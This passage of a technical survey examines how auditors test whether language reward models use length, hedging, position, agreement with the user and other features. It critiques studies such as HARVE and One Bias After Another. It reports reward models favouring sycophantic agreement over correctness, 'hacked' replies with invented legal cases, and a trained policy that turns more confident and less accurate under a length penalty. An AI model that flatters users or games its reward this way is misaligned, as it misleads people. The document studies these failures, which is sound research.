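| Average change, wrong to correct | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.63 | +0.77 |
| Scores that rose, wrong to correct (%) | 27.6 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 86.6 |

The percentages are easier to compare across reward models than the average changes, because the models may use different scales. InfoRM's scores moved in the expected direction less than a third of the time, yet its average change had the right sign. Many of its scores may not have changed at all.

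Testing both directions also rules out the explanation that a reward model penalises any contradiction between the new final answer and the working above it, rather than the error. Such a contradiction would lower the score whether the edit introduced an error or corrected one. If correctness adds c points and a contradiction subtracts d, introducing an error lowers the score by c + d, and correcting one raises it by c − d. For CausalRM, these changes are 0.76 and 0.77, so d is about zero if contradictions lower the score equally in both directions.

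The test is good evidence that the final answer affects the score, but weaker evidence for Yang and colleagues' interpretation of CausalRM's internal representation. The reward head takes only the 128 numbers as input, so any edit that changes the score must change those numbers. The result would be the same if they also encoded the length of the solution. Yang and colleagues test for length separately, but by comparing the average scores of shorter and longer solutions, which has the same weakness as the naive averages above.

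Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also use text edits to support their method. They compared two lengthened versions of a reply, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted off it. A standard reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while theirs did so 64.2% of the time.

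### Input effects and internal effects

If a well-controlled rewrite of a text's formality changes the score, formality is a rewarded attribute. This is an input effect, which covers every route from the text to the score. An internal effect is the change in score from editing the activations while the text stays the same. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, describes a shift from editing inputs to looking for the internal components responsible for a behaviour.

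If changing the text changes the score, that doesn't show which encoding in the model produced the change, or whether the direction found by a probe contributed to it. Two reward models could give the same score to every text even if only one of them uses that direction, so experiments that change only the text couldn't distinguish them.

Auditors can combine the two kinds of test with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the example of a patient who gives up nicotine, where the effect on their health may depend on whether they had been smoking or using patches. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the method to gender bias in language models, with individual neurons and attention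 heads as mediators.

For a reward model, the treatment is the change to the text, the mediator is the supposed encoding of formality and the outcome is the score. The auditor takes three measurements:

1. Score the informal reply and save its component along the direction p that stands for formality.
2. Score the formal rewrite.
3. Score the formal rewrite again, but reset its component along p to the saved value, using the subspace swap from the previous section.

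Suppose the original text scores 2, the rewrite scores 3, and the rewrite scores 2.4 when the encoding is set back to its old value. Restoring the encoding removes 0.6 of the one-point increase. The other 0.4 comes through something other than that encoding.

Putting the formal encoding into the informal reply instead can give a different answer, as with the two directions of patching in the previous section. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models. The 0.6 and 0.4 above must add up to one because both come from the same three scores, but 0.4 plus the rise in the informal reply's score after this reverse swap might not equal one.

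### The four possible outcomes

The table shows four simple reward functions. In each, the formal rewrite raises both g, the encoding of formality, and c, which measures the use of long words, from 0 to 1.

| Score | Informal reply | Formal rewrite | Formal rewrite with g reset to 0 | Input effect | Internal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + g | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + c | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
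| 2 + g − c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

**If both the rewrite and the reset change the reward**, the most natural explanation is that the model rewards formality and uses this encoding to do so, but a poor rewrite and a poor direction can together produce the same pattern. In the toy model, suppose the rewrite raises g by 1 and accidentally raises q by 0.3. The reward rises by 0.6, and resetting the component along the tilted direction (0.62, 0.78) lowers it by 1.2, even though the reward doesn't depend on formality. The reset removes twice what the rewrite added, which is a warning sign, but smaller errors would be harder to notice. Comparing RATE's two rewrites with each other reduces errors in the text, and a separate probe for quality can show whether the reset changes more than formality.

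If there is an input effect but no internal effect, the model rewards formal text, but the encoding that the probe found doesn't seem to be responsible. Before concluding this, the auditor should check that the rewrite changed the component along p, since otherwise the reset does nothing. A second copy of the encoding, or compensation by other components, could also hide an internal effect.

**An internal effect without an input effect.** This pattern may arise because two routes cancel, as in the third row, where the model rewards formality and penalises long words. A tilted direction, like the one behind the previous section's false positive, can produce the same pattern. The auditor can distinguish these explanations with another text edit, such as a formal rewrite that uses only short words. This rewrite should score higher than the informal reply if two routes were cancelling, and the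 same if the direction was tilted.

**If neither effect appears**, even though the rewrite clearly changed both the text and the encoding, that is good evidence that the model doesn't use the encoding to score these replies. It may still use the encoding to score other replies. A reward model might favour formality in job applications and penalise it in messages to friends, and these opposite effects could average to zero over a mixed set of prompts. The auditor should therefore check the effects for each kind of prompt as well as the overall average.

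## Do language reward models use the length, hedging and agreement that can be decoded from them?

Language reward models respond to length and hedging, but a probe's accuracy in decoding either concept is a poor predictor of how strongly that concept affects the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five openly available reward models by editing both the text and the last hidden state. The oldest, released by OpenAssistant in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are recent Skywork and AllenAI models built on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. These four rank at or near the top of RewardBench2, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the better reply.

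### One direction at the last layer

For each concept, Fein and colleagues wrote pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. They then used mean projection, described earlier, to remove s, the difference between the two groups' average last hidden states. At this layer, removing s amounts to editing the reward head.

Because the reward is r = w·h + b, this choice of direction has a simple consequence:

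w·s = (average score with the concept) − (average score without it).

The head's response to the direction is therefore just the average score gap between the two groups of texts. Like the erasures discussed earlier, the edit closes this gap by construction, and nearly closes it on new pairs of the same kind.

We learn more from the size of the gap before the edit, the effect of the edit on other kinds of text, and whether the edited model chooses better or worse replies. The two replies in each length or hedging pair respond to the same question and give the same answer, so the direction shouldn't be tilted towards correctness as it was in the toy model.

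### Length

Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K many times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) to each. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions only on correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose rewrite.

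All five models' preference for the correct solution depended on its length. DeBERTa preferred it 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The four newer models preferred the verbose version 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often than the concise one. Their developers had tried to train out a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

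The table compares these effects with the decodability of length. The AUC (AUROC) measures how well a probe separates verbose from concise solutions, with 0.5 as chance. The last column gives the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2. Arrows show the change after Fein and colleagues removed the length direction.

| Reward model | AUC for length | Verbose correct solution preferred (%) | Correlation of length and reward |
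|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 |

Length was hardest to decode in DeBERTa, yet removing it had by far the largest effect there. In the newer models, a probe decoded length almost perfectly, but its correlation with reward stayed level or rose after removal. Fein and colleagues don't make this comparison. It combines results from separate parts of their paper, covers only five models and mixes datasets, since the probe's AUC comes from maths solutions and the correlation from RewardBench2.

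The second and third columns avoid the last problem because both come from the maths solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B have almost the same AUC, but removing length changed AllenAI's preference by 19.3 points and Skywork's by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points.

A rise in the correlation doesn't mean that the edit failed. If a model penalises verbosity, removing the penalty raises the scores of long replies, and so the correlation should go up. What stands out is that the correlation was positive to begin with. In all four newer models, longer replies on RewardBench2 scored higher on average, although making a correct maths solution longer lowered its score. One explanation is that longer replies on RewardBench2 tend to be better. The increase was statistically significant only for AllenAI-Llama-8B. (For Skywork-Llama-8B, the published confidence interval doesn't contain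 the published correlation of 0.305, so one of them must be a misprint.)

DeBERTa's result is the strongest evidence that a reward model uses length. The length direction came from maths solutions, but removing it also eliminated most of the correlation between length and reward on the much more varied replies in RewardBench2, which the edit was not guaranteed to do by construction. DeBERTa also had little ability to judge quality that the edit could have removed by accident. It picked the best reply on RewardBench2 26.4% of the time before the edit and 24.2% after it, about the same as guessing among four replies.

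It is less certain that the newer models penalise length itself. The concise solutions were originals and the verbose ones were rewrites, so the models may have penalised padding, repetition or some other product of the rewriting. A second rewrite that shortened the verbose solutions again, as in Reber and colleagues' method, would help to separate these possibilities.

### Hedging

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four question-answering datasets. When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong maths answer higher with the hedge than without it only 0.7% of the time. The test doesn't edit hidden states, so the objections to erasure don't apply. Within this template, hedging greatly lowers the reward.

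After removal, the average loss of accuracy was close to zero in every model, as expected from how the direction was constructed. Fein and colleagues also found a pattern that the construction doesn't explain. The edited models tended to prefer the direct version of the correct answer when they had ranked the direct answers correctly, and the hedged version when they had ranked them wrongly. On the PlausibleQA dataset, for example, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version 72.0% of the time when its ranking had been correct and 32.4% when it had been wrong. They conclude that the edited models' preference for hedging reflects their real uncertainty.

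Some of this difference may come from how the questions were sorted. A model counts as correct when it gives the direct correct answer a high score, and the test then compares that same score with the hedged version's. Chance variation that raises the direct answer's score therefore makes the model more likely both to count as correct and to score the direct answer above the hedged one.

A test on RewardBench2 gives better evidence that the direction represents hedging in ordinary text. Fein and colleagues took 257 pairs of replies that the original and edited reward models ranked differently. They had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each reply expressed, from 1 to 10, without telling it which model had ranked which reply higher. The replies that the edited models ranked higher averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those that the original models ranked higher.

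Reward models don't penalise every kind of hedge, however. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, had GPT-5-mini remove words such as "likely" and "generally" from correct legal answers, which made the conclusions sound more certain than the law allows. They tested eight reward models on 70 pairs each. Six of the eight scored the hedged original higher in most pairs, and the average across models was 60% of pairs. One model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, scored it higher in only 21%. These hedges are part of what makes the answers correct, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" adds no information about the question. Testing only one of the two kinds could therefore mislead an auditor about the other.

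### Position

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour an answer because of its position in a list. They put the correct answer in each of four positions and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions, which would be zero for an unbiased model. The table shows their results on maths questions next to those for hedging, and how much each changed after removal.

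| Reward model | AUC for hedging | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | AUC for position | Spread of accuracy across positions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.812 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 0.653 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 1.000 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 0.888 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.869 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 0.642 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.931 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 0.935 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
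| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 0.889 | 17.2 → 16.0 |

As with length, how strongly the models encoded position did not match how much they used it. DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B encoded position about equally weakly, but removing it nearly eliminated a large position bias in DeBERTa and did not change a small one in Skywork-Llama-8B.

In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, by contrast, one projection reduced the AUC for position from 0.889 to 0.511, so a refitted probe could barely decode position, but almost all of the bias remained. Checking only the probe would have missed it. Fein and colleagues computed the directions from correct answers only, so the edit equalises the average scores of correct answers across positions, but wrong answers could still score higher in some positions than in others.

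### Agreement with the user

To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to the question. Reward models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they got right without the suggestion. The reward for agreeing with the user can therefore outweigh the reward for being correct.

They then removed a direction computed from replies that repeated the user's answer and replies that gave a different one. In the table, harmful agreement is the share of cases in which a model that was right switches to a wrong suggestion, and helpful agreement is the share in which a model that was wrong switches to a right one. The figures are unweighted averages over the four datasets.

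| Reward model | Harmful agreement (%) | Helpful agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |

Helpful agreement fell much more than harmful agreement. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the maths questions, where helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% while harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with signals the reward model needs, so a linear edit can't remove agreement without also removing those signals.

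The fall in helpful agreement doesn't support this conclusion by itself, because it is measured only on questions that the model gets wrong on its own. A model that ignored the user would still get nearly all of them wrong, so successful removal should also bring helpful agreement close to zero. The evidence that removal failed is that harmful agreement hardly changed.

A badly balanced set of pairs could produce this result. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 2 for agreeing with the user, and encodes the two in separate entries of the hidden state, so its weights are w = (1, 2). The template for the pairs doesn't specify whether the user's suggestion is right. If it always is, the replies that agree are also the correct ones, and the difference between the averages is s = (1, 1). Projecting s out of w leaves (−0.5, 0.5).

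| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and suggested by the user | 3 | 0 |
| Correct but not suggested | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong but suggested by the user | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and not suggested | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, a wrong suggestion from the user still scores higher than the correct answer (0.5 versus −0.5). A correct suggestion scores 0, the same as the three wrong answers, so the model would pick it about 25% of the time. In the five real models, helpful agreement ended up between 25.6% and 29.0%.

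This explanation is only a possible one, but it would be easy to test. If the suggestion were wrong and the alternative correct in half the pairs, the difference between the averages would be (0, 1), and removing it would leave a model that scores only correctness. The edit fails in this example because of how the auditor chose the pairs, not because agreement is complicated.

### Complex concepts and poor directions

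Fein and colleagues divide biases into two classes, which they describe as an empirical division based on whether a linear edit can reduce the bias. Length, hedging and position are low-complexity biases, which the edit can reduce. Agreement and a preference for the writing style of particular language models are high-complexity biases. For the style preference, they report mostly weak correlations with reward, averaging about 0.1 in size.

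For independent evidence, they ran one round of INLP for each concept and then refitted the classifier. They expected low-complexity concepts to be easy to decode at first and hard to decode after one removal. But the results for low- and high-complexity concepts overlapped. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC for writing style fell from 0.850 to 0.534, as expected for a low-complexity concept, while the AUC for length fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. Before any removal, position in Skywork-Llama-8B was harder to decode than writing style in any model.

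The AUC values for agreement, which range from 0.491 to 0.771, measure how well a classifier distinguishes agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. Low values suggest that the last hidden state represents the two kinds of agreement similarly, in which case no linear edit at that layer could remove only the harmful kind. They are not evidence that agreement lacks a direction of its own, because they don't measure how well agreement can be distinguished from disagreement.

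Some of the supposedly simple biases are also entangled with useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured whether each reward model preferred higher confidence when it was right. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, projecting out the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the same edit deleted useful information, lowering the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. An edit of half the strength left the correlation at 0.35.

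The layer may also matter. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) studied language models that write replies, and computed one direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong and another for agreeing with a user who is right. The two directions were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine was below 0.2 in middle layers. If reward models are similar, an auditor might be able to remove harmful agreement in a middle layer even if that is impossible at the last one.

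Agreement may also involve more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated opinion affects the answer through a small set of early attention heads, while a challenge such as "Are you sure?" acts through different heads that suppress the original answer. Fein and colleagues tested only stated opinions, so even a successful edit might leave the response to a challenge unchanged. Neither of these studies examined reward models.

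A failed linear edit is therefore weak evidence that a concept is complex. Before drawing that conclusion, an auditor should balance the pairs, try other layers and check whether removing several directions works better than removing one.

### Choosing the best of 64 replies

The tests closest to practical use used each reward model to choose the best of 64 replies to the same prompt. They measure whether the chosen replies get better, which removing a correlation doesn't guarantee. In the toy model, for example, the chosen replies got worse after formality was completely erased.

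Fein and colleagues used maths problems from GSM8K and open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, and tested on prompts they had not used to compute the length direction. For AlpacaEval, a judge compared the replies chosen by the edited and original reward models, adjusting for length, and a win rate above 50% favours the edit. The correlations are between length and reward among replies to the same prompt.

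| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
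| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

The edit shrank the correlations, as it should, but it also raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points, which was not an expected effect. The gain means that DeBERTa's use of length had been making it choose correct solutions less often. The other four models' accuracy hardly changed, so DeBERTa accounts for all of the average gain that Fein and colleagues report, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

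In the two maths tests, the newer models penalised a solution nearly three times as long as the original, but across 64 normal attempts at a problem, their scores had almost no correlation with length even before the edit. These results are consistent if length affects the models' scores only slightly over the range of ordinary solutions.

On AlpacaEval, four of the five models chose slightly better replies after the edit, while AllenAI-Llama-8B chose significantly worse ones. For this test, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 replies to each prompt. Unlike the maths pairs, these replies could differ in quality, so the direction may have partly encoded quality and the edit may have removed some of that information.

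They also tried an earlier method that estimates how reward depends on length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the average size was 0.116, slightly larger than before the correction. The reduction across all prompts was therefore misleading, because a reward model has to choose between replies to the same prompt.

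### Removing several directions from the reward head

Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, removes several directions at once by changing the reward head's weights from w to w − αPw, where P projects onto the span of the directions and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, this gives the same rewards as projecting the directions out of each input's last hidden state.

They developed it for pairs of a good reply and a "hacked" reply with a specific flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test. Their benchmark has 1,203 of these pairs in 13 categories. In the legal and policy categories, the hacked replies were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a simple preference for length can't explain most of the errors there. For each of eight reward models, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four legal or policy categories on which the model did worst and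 computed one direction per category.

On held-out pairs from those categories, the share in which the reward model preferred the good reply rose from an average of 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning the reward models on pairs from the benchmark raised it only to 69.6%, though the fine-tuning was light and left the reward head frozen. In the remaining categories the average rose from 79.9% to 80.9%, with small falls in three of the eight models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, it rose from 56.4% to 61.7%. (These averages come from the results for each model. The paper's text gives smaller gains for the chosen categories and for RM-Bench.)

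These gains are good evidence that the head's weights along these directions contributed to its errors, but they don't show which concepts the directions represent. Liu and colleagues computed each direction only from pairs in which the reward model had wrongly preferred the hacked reply. In every such pair, w·(h_hacked − h_good) is positive, so the average difference must point partly along w, whatever the replies contain. The directions' cosine with w averaged 0.24, compared with −0.05 when they were computed from all pairs, so the flaws didn't raise scores on average. Some directions also came from as few as three pairs.

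Some of the edited models' improvement may come from penalising the features instead of removing their effect. Liu and colleagues set the strength of the edit, α, between 1.10 and 2.50, always above the value at which the directions stop affecting the head's output, so the edited models penalise features they used to reward. With α = 2.5, a feature that used to add 1 point subtracts 1.5. RM-Mistral-7B, which was edited at this strength, accounts for about half of the total gain on RM-Bench.

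Liu and colleagues also computed a style direction from the longest and shortest quarters of the good replies, to capture length, elaboration and confidence together. Removing only this direction lowered the results in the chosen categories by 0.8 points on average, with changes ranging from −15.4 to +8.6 points across models. Removing the full directions for the hacked replies raised them by 16.7 points in the same analysis. Style alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and its effect varies between reward models as much as the effect of length does in Fein and colleagues' results.

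### What a policy does when length no longer pays

HARVE's tests, like most of those above, score existing replies. A policy in training can write new ones, and it may respond to an edited reward by exploiting a different feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this bias substitution and describe projecting a feature out of the reward as associational. The projection is guaranteed to remove the feature's correlation with the reward on the data used for the edit, but the correlation may return in the replies a policy learns to write.

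They demonstrated substitution with a simpler correction to the reward, a penalty for each token. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models above, and repeated the training with penalties of different sizes. With the largest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy on TriviaQA.

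The hedging results suggest why this happened. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and Skywork-Llama-8B already scores direct answers above hedged ones. Shorter, more confident replies would then score higher for both reasons. Lamparth and colleagues didn't train a policy on a reward model with its length direction projected out, so we don't know whether that edit would have the same side effect.

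Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every reply. The outcome depends on which replies the policy tends to write, and two policies can respond differently to the same corrected reward. They therefore recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two policies, and measuring length, confidence and agreement in the resulting replies.

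## Do the components and features that look important to a reward model change its score?

The tests so far check whether a chosen concept, such as length, affects the score. An auditor can also start from the reward model itself, ranking its components or learned features by how much they seem to contribute and then working out what the top ones represent. Most of these rankings come from measurements that leave the model unchanged. When researchers edited the highest-ranked parts, they often found that lower-ranked parts had larger effects.

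### Dividing the score among 64 components

Nadaf analysed two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with 32 layers each. Every layer has an attention component and an MLP, and each component adds its output to the hidden state. The last hidden state is therefore the sum of 64 outputs and the embedding e that the network starts from. In a model with a linear reward head, the score is a sum too:

r = w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·c₆₄ + b,

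where c₁ to c₆₄ are the components' outputs at the last token. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step just before the head.) Component attribution takes w·c as a component's contribution to the score, without editing anything.

By this measure, the score comes mostly from the end of the network. Nadaf used 200 preference pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs of each kind.

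Nadaf then took the first pair of each kind and patched the components one at a time, putting activations from the rejected reply into the run on the preferred one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of each component's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean both measures rank the components in the same order.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
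| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf, the paper's author, concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance in either model and recommends it only for exploration. But each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, so another pair might give a different result. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 GPU, so testing 100 pairs would take about 50 hours per model.

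### Why attribution and patching disagree

Attribution and patching can be expected to disagree somewhat, because attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the score, while patching measures its total effect. Suppose an early attention component detects a formal greeting and records it in an entry of the hidden state that has zero weight in the reward head. A late MLP reads that entry and adds one point along w. Attribution assigns the whole point to the MLP and nothing to the attention component, but patching either one changes the score by one point.

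The same reasoning applies to Nadaf's "reward lens", which multiplies the hidden state at each layer by w and tracks the difference between the two replies. This difference reached half of its final value about 90% of the way through Skywork and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM. Skywork's earlier layers may already have computed everything that matters and stored it in directions other than w, so the late rise doesn't mean that the model compares the replies late.

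On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), yet patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31 points) and the second (11.53). Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths in the network compensate if a late MLP's output changes, but nothing can replace what the early layers compute.

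Compensation by later components can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and the reward head come after it. If 5.60 is the difference between what this MLP adds to the two scores, then swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly that amount. If 5.60 is its contribution to one reply's score, it may add nearly the same amount to the other, and the swap would then change the score very little.

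A simpler explanation is how Nadaf's library handles replies of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter sequence. When the preferred reply is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, which is the only one the reward head uses. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, whatever that MLP computes. The paper doesn't report reply lengths, so this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check.

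The early effects may be too large for a related reason. At the first MLP, the hidden state reflects little more than the individual words, so copying by position combines each word of one reply with the MLP output for an unrelated word of the other. An effect of 30.31 points suggests that the swap disrupted the model. A swap that made the preferred reply look exactly like the rejected one would change the score only by that pair's score gap, and the gap averaged 6.4 points across Skywork's helpfulness pairs.

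If late effects were too small and early ones too large, the rank correlation could be negative even if attribution were a reasonable guide. The experiment doesn't support relying on attribution, but it doesn't establish how misleading attribution is either. A fairer test could compare attribution with path patching, which also measures direct effects, using many minimal pairs with the same number of tokens.

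### Six concept directions that all seem to matter

Nadaf also computed directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of replies, measured the cosine between each direction and w, and added each direction to the hidden state at strengths from −2 to 2. The slope is the change in score per unit of strength. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, show the slope divided by the cosine.

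| Concept | Cosine with w, Skywork | Slope, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.079 |

For Skywork, the ratio of slope to cosine is about 2.9 for every concept. We would expect this if Nadaf added the directions just before the reward head, where the slope for a direction v is w·v. Because v has length one, w·v is the length of w times the cosine, so the ratio is always the length of w. The paper doesn't state which layer it used for this table, but the library's default is the last one.

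If so, the Skywork slopes provide almost no information beyond the cosines. Nadaf takes the straight dose-response lines as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, but any direction gives a straight line at the last layer.

The ratios for ArmoRM vary by a factor of two, probably because it has no single w. Its score combines 19 heads with weights that depend on the prompt, and Nadaf computed the cosines from the average of the 19 heads' vectors. The slopes for ArmoRM therefore contain some information that the cosines don't.

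The signs in the Skywork table are also odd, because confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions have a positive component along w. If the directions come from the last layer, then on average the hedged replies must have outscored their counterparts in the hedging pairs, and the confident replies must have outscored theirs in the confidence pairs.

This can happen if both directions are tilted towards quality, like the one in the toy model. Suppose a hidden state encodes quality and hedging, and the reward head uses only quality. If the replies with the concept are half a unit higher in quality in both sets of pairs, the hedging direction is (0.5, 1) and the confidence direction is (0.5, −1). Both have a cosine of 0.45 with w = (1, 0), although neither hedging nor confidence affects the score.

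Nadaf's tests on edited text also conflict with the table. Skywork scored an authoritative tone lower than a hedged one and longer replies lower than shorter ones, even though the directions for confidence and verbosity both raise the score. These tests used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, which is too few to show which sign is right. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per concept.

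The agreement direction raises Skywork's score, while flattering agreement with a false claim lowers it. Nadaf tries to reconcile these results by suggesting that the model may reward agreement only when it is correct. But the agreement direction could also mostly represent the general quality of a reply. In that case, removing it from the reward head, which Nadaf proposes as a future experiment, would make the reward model worse at recognising good replies.

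There is some evidence that directions with different labels overlap in Skywork. Nadaf computed directions for four aspects of quality from preferred and rejected replies, and the pairwise cosines between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. An auditor could run the same comparison on the six concept directions, then remove what they share and measure the slopes again.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

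A sparse autoencoder avoids choosing the concepts in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. Researchers label a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

At the last layer of a reward model with a linear head, each feature adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Nadaf's library computes w·dᵢ for every feature, but Nadaf hasn't yet published results from it. The two studies below use autoencoders at earlier layers, where later computation can change a feature's effect, so the researchers had to edit features to measure their effects on the score.

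### A feature for safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states from three quarters of the way through the network.

To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen replies (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

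s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time. The check supports the labels, but neither s nor the ratings depend on what a feature does to the score.

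Shi and colleagues therefore multiplied the activation of one of the features, number 3389, by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs about safety and 20 from ordinary chat. The scores of the chosen replies rose by an average of 1.04 on safety and 0.02 on chat. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feature is a mechanism specific to safety and not just a correlated signal.

The rise on safety pairs is evidence that the feature can affect the score. The chat result is less informative than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues note, the feature is nearly inactive on chat, so multiplying it by five hardly changed those hidden states. Testing whether the reward model would respond to the feature in chat would require adding it there.

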